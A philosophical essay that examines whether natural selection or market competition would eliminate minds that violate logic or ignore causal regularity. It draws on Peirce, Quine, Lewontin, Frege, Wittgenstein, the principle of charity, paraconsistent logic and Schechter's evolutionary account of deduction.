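# Would natural selection or competition eliminate minds that ignore logic?

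## The claim that minds which ignore logic do not last

Several philosophers, biologists and economists have held that a mind which contradicts itself, reasons invalidly or expects no regularity in the world would soon lose out to minds without those faults. In nature it would leave fewer descendants, and in a market it would lose money. The philosophical version of this claim belongs to evolutionary epistemology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, people in that field look to natural selection to explain why senses and reasoning are reliable and fit the world.

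The claim covers two faults that can occur separately. Some agents violate a *logical constraint*, a requirement of consistency or valid inference on beliefs, probabilities or preferences. Others disregard *causal regularity*, the stable dependence of effects on causes that lets past experience guide action. Someone who expects tomorrow's bread to be poisonous because bread has always been nourishing so far disregards causal regularity but need not contradict themselves. We can call an agent with either fault a *non-conforming agent*, as long as we say which fault we mean.

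### Why argument cannot do the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and rationality, gave reasons in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) to think that no argument can correct every mind that ignores logic. He considers all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. The claim that every mind does X then has about two to the trillionth chances to be false, and the claim that some mind does X has as many chances to be true. So for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, there is probably a possible mind that rejects it.

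The count is only suggestive, since many chances for an exception do not guarantee one. Yudkowsky's physical version of the argument is stronger. Suppose a mind assents to an argument when a certain transistor puts out +3 volts. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at the right moment and sets the output to −3 volts. This would break no law of physics. An argument could convince every mind only if it could stop the man from outside, and arguments have no such power. Whether an argument convinces a mind therefore depends on the machinery that processes it.

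This point, often taken to be about ethics, also holds for mathematics and science. *Modus ponens* is the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". A mind could accept both premises and never draw the conclusion. Adding a premise that B follows from the other two does not help, because the mind can accept that as well and still not conclude B. Lewis Carroll built a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise on this regress, and Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. In induction, minds can disagree even when they follow the same rules of probability. Yudkowsky describes a reasoner who has drawn four red balls and one white from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, which gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball is red. Another mind can start from a different belief about the barrel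 and arrive at 2/7 without making a logical error.

Minds that ignore logic would be eliminated, if at all, by the consequences of their actions. Suppose a mind wants to live, believes a cup holds poison, and concludes that it should drink. Nobody can argue it out of that conclusion, but it will die if it drinks the poison.

### Peirce and Quine

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce stated the claim in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), eighteen years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He wrote that a habit of inference is good if it yields true conclusions from true premises, and that whether it does so is a question of fact, regardless of any impulse we feel to accept the conclusion. He called being logical in practical matters "the most useful quality an animal can possess" and reasoned that it might therefore result from natural selection.

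Peirce limited the claim to practical matters, a reservation that people who repeat it tend to drop. On other subjects, he thought, an animal probably gains more from a mind full of pleasing and encouraging visions, whether or not they are true, so selection might produce a tendency to reason badly. In the same essay, he says that a man who resolutely believes fire will not burn him will run into inconveniences, and these expose him to correction. If death is annihilation, a man who believes he will go straight to heaven is also wrong, but he takes pleasure in the belief and can never be disappointed or corrected.

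Peirce explains "logicality" as "a wise union of security with fruitfulness of reasoning" in a parenthesis that appears in a revised text of the essay but not in the 1877 printing. This requires much more than consistency, since an animal that believed almost nothing would be consistent but would starve.

Nietzsche suggested in the 1880s that many beings who reasoned differently from us had perished, but the best-known statement of the idea is in W. V. Quine's 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". Quine wrote that creatures "inveterately wrong in their inductions" have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die ...". Sharon Street used the sentence as the epigraph to *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2020). Quine was explaining why our sense of which things are alike, on which our generalisations depend, should match real divisions in nature. Sankey (2021) points out in *Induction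 and Natural Kinds Revisited* that Quine saw the explanation was circular, because the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but was not troubled by this.

Quine's well-known claim is only about induction. It concerns creatures that get causal regularities wrong and doesn't address what happens to creatures that contradict themselves. In a longer passage, which Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, Quine writes that selection "presumably" produced the animal sense of similarity that serves our primitive expectations, and that theoretical science later develops standards of similarity that move away from it. Peirce and Quine therefore both tie the effect of selection to everyday matters, where mistakes soon have consequences.

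### What selection needs

Neither of them said what conditions selection needs to do this. The usual reference is *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. Anything with these properties will evolve, whether it is a molecule, an organism or a whole population. Lewontin names no mechanism of inheritance, and says that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. A habit of reasoning that pupils copy from teachers could therefore be subject to selection.

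The third principle needs correcting because, as Godfrey-Smith (2007) notes in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the trait has to be heritable but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success after that. Inheritance can also be inexact, as long as parents and offspring resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random do.

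*Fitness* is an agent type's expected success at leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. Textbooks often measure it by number of offspring, but Godfrey-Smith shows that this can mislead because it ignores how fast individuals reproduce. Suppose type A splits in two every day and type B every second day. Every individual has two offspring, yet A soon outnumbers B because A multiplies by 2 each day and B only by √2, about 1.41.

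Natural selection does not require competition in the ordinary sense either. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the population grows, which is selection even though neither strain takes anything from the other.

### Three routes to consistency

Selection is only one way consistency might spread. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, whose interest is in advanced AI, considers how arguments for coherent preferences could affect a real creature, since their soundness alone will not change it. Preferences are *coherent* when they fit the axioms of expected utility theory, which roughly means that the agent acts as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. Grace lists three routes by which the arguments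 could have an effect.

**The agent reforms itself.** Grace imagines an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. If the program prefers keeping money to spending it on nothing, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices.

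An agent's designers have an incentive to make it more coherent, and a selection procedure that rewards success tends to favor more coherent agents, whether or not the agents themselves care about coherence.

**Consistent rivals beat it.** Here nobody corrects the agent. Others do better, and there come to be more of them.

Self-reform removes the fault and keeps the mind, but the agent must be able to notice the inconsistency, care about it and make the change. An agent that cannot get from "this policy wastes my money" and "I want my money" to "I should change the policy" is in the same position as the little grey man, so self-reform works best on minds that are already mostly logical. The other two routes don't need the agent's cooperation, and the claim that illogical minds do not last has to rest mainly on them. Those two routes overlap, since a breeder who discards poor performers is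 both a maker and a source of selection. Godfrey-Smith remarks that biology has no theoretical need to separate natural from artificial selection.

Grace analyzes only self-reform and expects the other routes to be similar. That seems optimistic to the extent that rivalry, unlike self-reform, depends on who else is around.

### The argument in premises

With these parts in hand, the claim becomes an argument that one can check step by step:

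1. An agent that violates a logical constraint behaves differently from one that does not.
2. The difference in behaviour costs the agent resources or offspring.
3. Rivals without the fault exist.
4. Descendants or copies inherit the difference, and it lasts long enough to matter.

Therefore, agents that violate logical constraints disappear.

Changing only the first premise and the conclusion gives a parallel argument about agents that ignore causal regularity. In both versions, any premise can be false while the others are true.

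Premise 1 fails when the fault never affects behaviour. A person may hold two contradictory beliefs that never bear on the same decision. Grace illustrates the general problem with two cars parked in driveways. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are deadlocked over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. For now, both cars stay where they are. Grace expects them to behave differently eventually, but until they do, selection cannot favour one over the other.

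Whether premise 2 holds depends on the environment. Lewontin reports experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA that replicate in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutation was an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. The harm done by faults of reasoning could well vary with the environment in the same way, and Peirce's pleasing visions would be a case where such a fault is a benefit.

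Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. If every member of a population makes the same mistake, selection cannot replace them with better reasoners until some appear.

Premise 4 has two parts, one about inheritance and one about time. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which disease kills one type faster than another but nobody has yet reproduced. This culling does not by itself amount to evolution. If bad reasoning came from hunger or a blow to the head, many of the people affected could die without the next generation reasoning any better. For the second part, Lewontin gives a formula for pollen types that compete to fertilise the same plants. If the better type fertilises *m* times as many ovules, the frequency of the worse type falls from *p*₀ to about *p*₀*m*⁻ᵗ after *t* generations. In the evening primrose, *m* was 2.7 for one pair of types, so a tenfold decline would take 2.3 generations.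 With an advantage of one per cent, it would take about 231 generations, or nearly six thousand years for humans at twenty-five years a generation. An environment that changed sooner could reverse the advantage before it had much effect.

Another popular argument runs in the opposite direction, from our survival to our rationality. As the philosopher Richard Feldman sets it out, true beliefs help survival more than false ones, so reliable ways of forming beliefs help more than unreliable ones. The argument concludes that we must be rational, because reliable ways are rational and we have evolved. Feldman objects that a strategy can be advantageous without our having it (the gap at premise 3), and that selection need not favour only, or even mainly, reliable strategies (the gap at premise 2). Human behaviour also fits the argument poorly. Grace points to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices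 between lotteries in which people's answers fit no consistent set of values, and observes that whatever forces push towards coherence have not removed such patterns from us in hundreds of thousands of years. Those forces could be weak, or something could be pushing the other way. Grace suggests that hypocrisy may be advantageous in social animals.

### Becoming rarer and dying out

Even if all four premises hold, they imply only that minds that ignore logic become a smaller share of the population, not that they disappear. The phrase "survival of the fittest", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Herbert Spencer in 1864, can easily be taken to imply that the rest do not survive.

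In Godfrey-Smith's example of two types, one type grows in number while its share of the population shrinks. If there are 500 of each at the start and food is unlimited, after ten days there are 512,000 of type A and 16,000 of type B. B has fallen from half of the population to three per cent, even though there are thirty-two times as many B's as at the start.

If the food supports only 1,000 individuals and the surplus die at random, the shares change as before, but three per cent now means about 30 B's after ten days, and about one is left after twenty. The last of them will soon die by chance. A limit on resources turns a relative disadvantage into extinction, so competition matters more to the strong claim than to selection as such.

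Even a limit is not always enough. Lewontin notes that the worse of two types goes extinct only if its disadvantage stays the same however rare it becomes and no selection at another level opposes the trend. Tobacco plants, for example, have genes that prevent self-fertilisation, and a pollen grain's success depends on which of these genes the receiving plant has. Selection in that case always ends with all the variants in equal numbers.

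The claim that an agent that ignores logic *cannot* survive means that its numbers would shrink even without rivals. The claim is true of a mind that drinks poison, but not of one whose preferences cost it a dollar a week, unless it has no other money.

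## What it would be for a mind to ignore logic

The argument's first premise was that violating a logical constraint changes behaviour. Whether this is true depends on the violation, and "ignoring logic" could mean at least five things:

- **Holding two contradictory beliefs.** When a woman plans her week, she believes that the clinic closes on Fridays. When a friend asks about it, she believes that it opens every weekday.
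- **Using an invalid rule.** A hiker knows that if a bear is in the cave, there will be tracks outside. He sees tracks and concludes that a bear is in the cave, though the bear may have left.
- **Failing to draw a valid conclusion.** A forager believes that mushrooms with white gills are poisonous and that this mushroom has white gills. She never puts the two together, and eats it.
- **Denying a logical law in words.** The philosopher Graham Priest maintains that some contradictions are true. One of his examples is the sentence "This sentence is false", which he takes to be both true and false.
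- **Having no beliefs that logic could apply to.** A bacterium finds sugar by changing direction less often while the concentration is rising. It has no beliefs, so it cannot have contradictory ones.

Nobody draws every conclusion that follows from their beliefs. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. For example, "it is raining here" implies "it is raining here or it is raining on Mars". Failing to draw a conclusion is a fault only when the conclusion matters to what the agent is doing.

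An occasional slip is also different from using an invalid rule. Schechter, in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, grants that people do badly in some experiments on deduction, but he thinks most of their errors come from misapplying good rules. If he is right, low scores in those experiments are poor evidence that people's rules are invalid.

### Accepting a rule

The forager's trouble is not that she lacks information, and Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue is the classic demonstration of why more information might not help her. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise takes two steps and a conclusion from Euclid:

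- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it to accept Z by logic. Achilles asks it to grant C, which says that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, which Achilles should write down as D. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

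Achilles keeps giving the Tortoise more beliefs, but the Tortoise lacks a way of getting from some beliefs to others. An agent that accepts a premise gains one more belief, while an agent that accepts a rule gains what Peirce called a habit of inference, which leads it to believe the conclusion once it believes the premises. Frege respected this difference in his own system of logic. Conant (1991) points out in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought* that Frege wrote his rules of inference in ordinary prose and thought it a confusion to try to express them in his logical notation, because the system already depends on them.

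The Tortoise assents to every logical principle put to it, so an examiner who asked only which statements it accepts would find nothing wrong. The same examiner would find fault with Priest, who rejects a law that most logicians regard as basic but presumably crosses the road as carefully as they do. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle used this kind of mismatch between words and actions against people who said that everything is both so and not so. He asked why such a man walks to Megara when he thinks he should, and why he does not walk into a well one morning, and concluded that the man does not believe what he says. The argument has little force against Priest, who thinks that only a few contradictions are true and that none of them concern things like wells. But it suggests that what people say about logic is a poor guide to how they will act.

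### What follows from a contradiction

Contradictory beliefs look much more dangerous than a contrary opinion about logic, because in classical logic (the standard kind that textbooks teach) a single contradiction entails every statement whatever. Suppose somebody believes both that a cup holds poison and that it does not. The proof has five lines:

1. The cup holds poison and the cup does not hold poison.
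2. The cup holds poison. (From 1, since "P and Q" entails P.)
3. The cup holds poison or the sea is boiling. (From 2, since "P or Q" is true if P is.)
4. The cup does not hold poison. (From 1 again.)
5. The sea is boiling. (From 3 and 4, since one of the two statements in line 3 is true and it is not the one about the cup.)

The same proof works for any statement, not just the one about the sea. If an agent believed everything its beliefs entailed, a single contradiction would therefore make it believe, for every possible action, both that the action was the best one and that it was not. It could not choose between eating and not eating. If real minds worked like this, premise 1 would be true of anyone with a single pair of contradictory beliefs, and they would soon die.

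Real minds do not work like this, partly because a proof establishes only that line 5 would be true if line 1 were. A person who reaches line 5 can go back and give up line 1 instead of believing line 5. Gilbert Harman built his account of reasoning in *Change in View* (1986) around this difference between what follows from our beliefs and how we should revise them.

People also keep their beliefs in compartments. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs were inconsistent, but he was not paralysed, and he did not conclude that the sea was boiling. He explained that his beliefs came in overlapping fragments, each consistent, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He never reached line 1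 because he never put all the fragments together.

Lewis's three beliefs could not all be true, so at least one was false, and acting on it could still have sent him the wrong way. But a perfectly consistent person who held the same false belief in every situation would get lost more often than Lewis did. In such cases the harm comes from being wrong about a street. Being inconsistent as well need not add to that harm, and may even limit it.

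Logicians have built *paraconsistent* systems, in which a contradiction does not entail everything. One of the earliest, which Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948, is close to a formal version of Lewis's fragments. Jaśkowski pictured a discussion in which each speaker is consistent but the speakers disagree. If one asserts P and another asserts not-P, the discussion contains both statements, but nobody has asserted "P and not-P", so line 1 never appears.

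Priest's own system, from 1979, accepts line 1 and blocks the last step. Every statement is true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. If "the cup holds poison" is both true and false, and "the sea is boiling" is only false, then lines 1 to 4 are all at least true but line 5 is not, so the step from 3 and 4 to 5 is invalid. Losing this step is a drawback, because we use it all the time: the keys are in the coat or the bag, they are not in the coat, so they are in the bag. Priest answers that we may still use it wherever we have no reason to suspect a contradiction. An agent that followed this advice would behave like a classical reasoner almost everywhere, so selection would have very little to act on.

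In some cases, inconsistent beliefs even seem reasonable. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in his book and believes each one, but who writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain mistakes. The statements and the preface cannot all be true. But suppose the book makes 300 independent statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, just under 5 per cent, so the author would be rash to leave the preface out. To be consistent, he would have to expect a flawless book or give up a statement he has good reason to believe.

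Some philosophers reply that the author should think in degrees of confidence. These can be coherent, meaning that they fit a probability distribution, even if he is 99 per cent sure of each statement and only 5 per cent sure that they are all true. This may be the better description, but he still relies on each statement and stays ready to correct the book. Similarly, someone who has buried food in 300 places might expect to find it in each one, yet bury more than he needs because some of it will be gone. If he made his beliefs consistent by deciding that all the food would still be there, he would be more likely to starve.

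### Beings with other laws of thought

The woman with the clinic and the author with his preface are mostly logical. The claim that illogical minds die out also suggests a more radical case, a mind that reasons by contrary laws throughout. Frege imagined such beings in the introduction to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), where he attacked psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human beings happen to think. He asked what defenders of psychologism would say if we discovered beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and led to contrary results in practice as well. According to Frege, they could say only that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. He would call the beings' thinking "a hitherto unknown kind of madness", because psychology cannot answer the further question of which of us is right.

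Frege made premise 1 true of these beings by stipulation when he added that the difference would appear in practice, but it is less clear that he described anything. David Cerbone, in a chapter of Crary and Read's *The New Wittgenstein* (2000), finds two incompatible answers in Frege's text. Where Frege treats the laws of logic as rules for how one ought to think, the beings are possible. He says we may be unable to reject the law that everything is identical with itself, but we can still suppose that others reject it, though not that they are right. Elsewhere Frege treats logic as something people must share before they can disagree. Two people can dispute about the moon only if one's assertion contradicts the other's. On this view, beings outside logic would have no judgments that could contradict ours.

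Conant reads the whole passage as leading the reader to this second position. On his reading, the defender of psychologism faces a dilemma. If the beings' judgments conflict with ours, the two are logically incompatible, so the beings are subject to logic after all. If their judgments merely differ from ours, they disagree with us no more than the moos of two cows disagree, and we have no reason to suppose that they are thinking. Conant concludes that we have not yet given the words "illogical thought" any meaning. He does not call such thought impossible, because that would suggest we knew what we were ruling out. Cerbone objects that Frege never withdrew his claim that such beings are possible, and that the text cannot support so elaborate a reading. Cerbone seems to be right about the text, but his objection does not answer the dilemma.

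Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what this madness would really be like, and he gave an example in his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Some people pile timber in heaps of varying height and sell it at a price proportional to the area each heap covers. They even justify this by saying that whoever buys more timber must pay more. Wittgenstein imagines trying to correct them by taking a heap they consider small and spreading its logs over more ground. They might be convinced, or they might answer, "Yes, now it's a lot of wood and costs more", and that would be the end of the matter. He concludes that we would presumably say they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and have quite a different system of payment.

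Cerbone replaces the sellers' word "more" with "plonk". Suppose they call a heap "plonk wood" when it covers a large area, even if someone has only spread the same wood out. We would never translate "plonk" as "more". We might guess that it means "more valuable", perhaps because the sellers hold some belief about spirits. They appeared to be making a mistake only because their word sounded like ours.

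In a 1965 article on Wittgenstein and logical necessity, Barry Stroud took the wood sellers to mean roughly what we mean and asked what else they would have to believe. For example, they would have to accept that a man could buy as much wood as he could possibly lift, drop it, and find that he had just lifted more wood than he could possibly lift. Stroud argued that the further we follow them, the less we understand. Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers* that Stroud placed Wittgenstein between Frege, for whom the sellers must be insane, and a conventionalism that leaves us free to imagine other ways of counting and inferring. On this reading, necessity rests on what Wittgenstein called facts of our natural history. As a consequence, Philie writes in *Wittgenstein on Logical Necessity*, we can conceive that there are people who add two to two and do not get four,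 but we cannot make sense of the concepts they would be using.

On Conant's reading, Wittgenstein continues Frege's aim of getting readers to notice that they have imagined nothing definite. Tripodi (2013), in *Wittgenstein*, doubts that this aim explains the examples, because one would have been enough to expose an illusion, and Wittgenstein also invented people who measure with elastic rulers and people whose numbers stop at five.

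Selection could act on the wood sellers whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose they buy and sell wood at one coin per square metre of ground it covers. An outsider buys four cubic metres of timber stacked on one square metre for one coin, spreads it a metre deep over four square metres, and sells it back for four coins. If he keeps doing this, the sellers will run out of coins, whatever they mean by "a lot of wood". If no outsider comes, they may continue trading this way for centuries. Wittgenstein remarked that a person who draws different conclusions from ours comes into conflict with society and with other practical consequences.

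### Must a successful creature be logical?

The *argument from charity* generalizes the doubts about Frege's beings. It starts from how we find out what others think. Quine imagined someone who applies to "and" all the laws we apply to "or", and the reverse. We would say that this person had swapped the two words, not that he had discovered a rival logic. Quine made the same point about reports of "pre-logical" peoples, writing that pre-logicality is "a trait injected by bad translators". Suppose a translator claims that the natives accept the sentence "q ka bu q" and that it means "q and not q". The natives' acceptance of the sentence is the best evidence that "ka" and "bu" do not mean "and" and "not".

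Donald Davidson extended this in the 1970s from logic to belief in general. We can identify a stranger's false belief about the moon only if we credit the stranger with many true ones, for otherwise nothing would make it a belief about the moon. Daniel Dennett argued that to treat something as having beliefs is to predict what it will do by working out what it would be rational to do, as people do when they play against a chess computer. If a creature regularly gets what it needs, the beliefs that best explain its success will be mostly true and mostly consistent. It would follow that no thoroughly illogical creature could thrive, since we would have to interpret any creature that thrived as logical. On this view, there never were any thoroughly illogical minds for selection to eliminate.

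Stephen Stich objected that we understand irrational people all the time. His example, from 1981, is a boy who sells lemonade at twelve cents a glass, takes a quarter, and hands back eleven cents. We easily see that he has miscalculated. Dennett replied that we expect the boy to blush and hand over two more cents when we point this out, so we are still assuming that he is largely rational. He added that if we ask exactly which false belief the boy had, no answer may quite fit.

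Stich's positive proposal was that interpretation requires similarity to ourselves. When we say that someone believes it will rain, we compare their state of mind with the one that would lead us to say "it will rain". If their mind works too differently from ours, the comparison breaks down. But human beings reason badly in well-known ways, and a creature with the same bad habits would be easy for us to interpret. A creature that reasoned flawlessly in a way quite unlike ours might be impossible. (Stich's doubts about whether evolution favours true beliefs are a separate matter.)

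This objection succeeds against the strong conclusion. If we cannot describe a creature's states in our own vocabulary, the limit is in our powers of description, and the creature may still have an organised inner life that controls its behaviour. The principle of charity is also most effective as an argument against wholesale illogic. Quine can retranslate "and" for a whole people, but retranslating a single word will not make sense of a forager who recites the rule about white gills and then eats the mushroom. An interpreter with enough freedom in attributing desires can describe any behaviour as coherent, even hers, but the mushroom kills her however her behaviour is interpreted.

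### What selection could act on

Selection acts only on what agents do and the consequences for them, so it affects the five cases very unequally. Using an invalid rule is the case most exposed to selection, because an agent repeats the rule's errors across many subjects and offspring or pupils can acquire it. Even then, selection eliminates the rule only if the errors do the agent enough harm. The hiker who infers a bear from tracks loses only a dry place to sleep when the bear has gone, and the lemonade seller's bad arithmetic earns him two cents a glass until his customers notice.

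Failing to draw a conclusion matters when the conclusion would have changed the action, as it would have for the forager. But selection acts in the same way on foragers who never learned about white gills. A population could become safer because its members knew more about mushrooms, even if they reasoned no better.

Contradictory beliefs are harder for selection to eliminate, because they harm an agent only when it acts on a false one. Lewis, with his inconsistent beliefs about a street, may do as well as a consistent rival, or better. So may an author who believes every claim in his book but admits in the preface that some are probably wrong.

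Denying a logical law in words does the denier no harm unless other people punish it. The medieval philosopher Avicenna proposed that an obstinate denier of the law of non-contradiction should be subjected to fire and beaten, since he holds that pain and no pain are the same. Selection would then act only against denying the law aloud, since a denier who kept quiet would be safe.

Selection acts on the bacterium even though it can't make logical errors. One that changed direction less often while the sugar was falling would keep swimming away from its food and leave fewer descendants. Bacteria have survived for more than three billion years without making inferences.

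## How valid reasoning could raise an organism's chances

If bacteria can get by without making inferences, anyone who thinks that selection favours valid reasoning has to say what an animal gains from it. Schechter probably makes the fullest attempt. He appeals to natural selection to explain why human beings are as good at logic as they are, not to show that bad reasoners die. But his explanation works only if reasoning badly was a disadvantage, so it is also a defence of premise 2.

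### Why our logical beliefs match the logical facts

After thinking a matter over and discussing it, people mostly believe logical truths, such as that every walrus is a walrus, and disbelieve logical falsehoods. Schechter thinks this needs explaining because he takes logic to be objective. He means that logical statements are true or false, that their truth does not depend on our thoughts, language or customs, and that very few of the possible ways of reasoning are correct. We can explain why Arthur Conan Doyle had true beliefs about Sherlock Holmes, since he made Holmes up. We also have some idea why our beliefs about trees are mostly true, since we can see trees. But on this view, we neither made logic up nor perceive it. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field raised a similar problem about mathematics.

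The first step is to trace our beliefs in logical truths back to reasoning. Consider the statement "if A is true, and B is true if A is, then B is true". Someone who has never seen it can suppose that A is true and that B is true if A is, and infer B. They can then drop the supposition and believe the whole statement without relying on any premises. So we are right about logical truths because we reason by reliable rules, which yield true conclusions from true premises.

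Schechter separates the question of how deduction works from the question of how we came to be able to do it, just as we can ask how the eye works or how animals came to have eyes. He thinks the first question has a short answer. Our deductive rules cannot lead from truths to a falsehood, so the mind doesn't need to keep checking them against the logical facts. The hard question is how we came to have such rules.

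A rule of reasoning could have spread by natural selection because it led to true conclusions. Its validity would then help explain why we have it. Without such a link, it would not be enough to explain why we have the rule and point out that it is valid. If our ancestors had adopted *modus ponens* because a king liked the sound of it, for example, its validity would have played no part in its adoption, and our success would still look like luck.

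### What selection can explain

Schechter uses dice to show how much selection can explain. In the example, somebody rolls many sets of five dice, each set a different colour, keeps the sets that come up all sixes, and throws the rest away. The chance of five sixes is 1 in 7,776, so about ten of 77,760 sets should remain on average. Discarding the other sets explains why every remaining set shows sixes, but any particular set, such as the blue one, came up sixes by chance.

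In the same way, selection may explain why most people reason validly, but not why you do. You reason validly because you inherited the trait from ancestors, the first of whom got it through mutation and other chance events. Schechter thinks the fact about the population is what needs explaining. If millions of creatures got their rules of inference at random, a few good reasoners among them would not be surprising. He is less sure what to say about his own case, since it is hard to be content with the idea that one's own reliability is a fluke.

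The dice example also depends on premise 3, because a set has to come up sixes before anyone can keep it. Similarly, mutation, perhaps helped by earlier selection for other traits, had to produce the first valid reasoners before selection could favor them.

### The uses of "or" and "not"

Valid rules govern concepts such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", so Schechter first asks why a creature would have these concepts. Suppose that the senses produce only simple beliefs, such as "there is a fly here", and that only simple beliefs guide action. Logical concepts could then help only as steps from one simple belief to another. But adding "or" and "not", with their usual rules, yields no simple conclusion that the creature could not already draw from its simple premises, and it does not shorten the reasoning.

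He rejects both suppositions. We can tell just by looking that there is no dog in the office, or that a distant object is either blue or green, and other people can tell us things of any complexity. Complex beliefs also guide action directly. Suppose you want water and see a glass. If you believe it holds water, you pick it up and stop searching. If you believe it holds vodka, you leave it and search elsewhere. If you believe it holds water or vodka, you look more closely and perhaps take a sip, which neither of the simple beliefs would have led you to do.

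A creature could manage this without the concept "or", but it would need a separate concept for each combination that "or" can express, such as "blue-or-green". With 100 simple concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and each new simple concept adds another pair for every simple concept the creature already has.

Schechter also draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who thinks that logical vocabulary lets people state the inferences they are already disposed to make. The hiker who infers a bear from tracks may do so out of habit. Once he can think "if there are tracks, there is a bear in the cave", he can check this belief against the day when the bear had left. On this suggestion, a creature with the concept "if" can improve its own methods of reasoning, which could well be worth more to it than any single conclusion.

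### How a conclusion can help when it contains nothing new

Reasoning validly with concepts is different from merely having them. As John Stuart Mill recognized, the conclusion of a valid argument contains no information that was not in the premises. This is because the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. If an animal gains no new information by reasoning validly, it is hard to see how doing so could help it leave more descendants.

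Schechter describes an animal that believes a predator is in one of two groves, and then learns that it is not in the second. The animal now has all the information it needs, but it will not stay out of the first grove until it puts the two beliefs together. Schechter concludes that valid inference turns information into a form that can guide action. This matters because information arrives in pieces. For example, the animal may have seen the predator enter the trees at dawn and looked into one of the groves at noon.

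We can compare three animals in this position. The first draws the valid conclusion and goes to the safe grove. The second draws no conclusion and picks a grove at random, so it meets the predator half the time. The third uses an invalid rule, "A or B; not B; so not A", and concludes that the predator is in neither grove, so it also picks at random and meets the predator half the time. Both do worse than the valid reasoner, but in this case reasoning badly is no worse than not reasoning. If selection for valid inference works this way, it acts as much against creatures that miss conclusions as against creatures that draw wrong ones.

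### From groves to Mars

Even if this is right, it seems to explain too little. Selection could have favored good reasoning about food, danger, mates and shelter, but hardly about algebraic geometry or the geology of Mars. It could have favored the ability to handle short, simple statements, but probably not the ability to follow an argument of thirty steps. Finally, valid rules never lead from truth to falsehood in any possible world, but selection could have favored rules only for working in the actual world, because working in other possible worlds doesn't give an animal more offspring.

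Animals have strategies that fail outside their usual surroundings. Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes a species of toad that learns in a single trial to avoid a noxious millipede. But the same toad will keep swallowing small metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its way of deciding what is good to eat works on most things that toads meet, but not on pellets. Perhaps human deduction is similar, and we now face problems on which it fails.

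Robert Nozick accepted part of this doubt, suggesting that logical principles may seem self-evident because they have been true, or "true enough", for long enough to influence our evolution. Schechter is reluctant to accept even that much. People have used deduction to put astronauts on the Moon, which would be surprising if it were reliable only for problems like avoiding predators. The doubt is also self-undermining, because anyone who concludes that we reason badly about everything except food and danger has reached that conclusion by reasoning about something else. And if even our rules of deduction might fail in some possible world, we could hardly trust our other beliefs about what must be true.

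Schechter answers that the wide reach of our rules is a by-product. Selection favoured rules that in fact preserve truth for a limited range of simple statements and that take little memory and effort to use. Rules that work for any subject, at any length and in any possible world meet both demands well. Biologists explain many traits as side effects in this way. The explanation would be disappointing only if the favoured trait had nothing to do with reliability. If our ancestors had become logical as a side effect of growing large ears, for example, our success at logic would still be an accident.

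### Is one general rule cheaper than many local ones?

The by-product answer depends on Schechter's argument that the structure of logic is relatively simple, so that a rule much like one of ours, but not valid everywhere, would need extra conditions. An animal that used "A or B; not B; so A" only for predators would have to check each time whether the subject was a predator. A rule that failed only in some remote possible world would need an exception for circumstances the animal never met.

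This is convincing up to a point, but some invalid rules are just as short as valid ones. The hiker's rule, "if A then B; B; so A", needs no extra conditions and gives the right answer wherever bears are the usual reason for tracks. It becomes a problem when an animal uses it on everything. An animal that reasoned "if a bush has ripe berries, it has leaves; this bush has leaves; so it has ripe berries" would search every bush in the forest. For the rule to be useful, the animal would have to limit it to the cases where it works, and these limits are the extra burden that Schechter has in mind. So this objection doesn't defeat his claim, at least when the choice is between rules for a mind that already reasons about many kinds of things.

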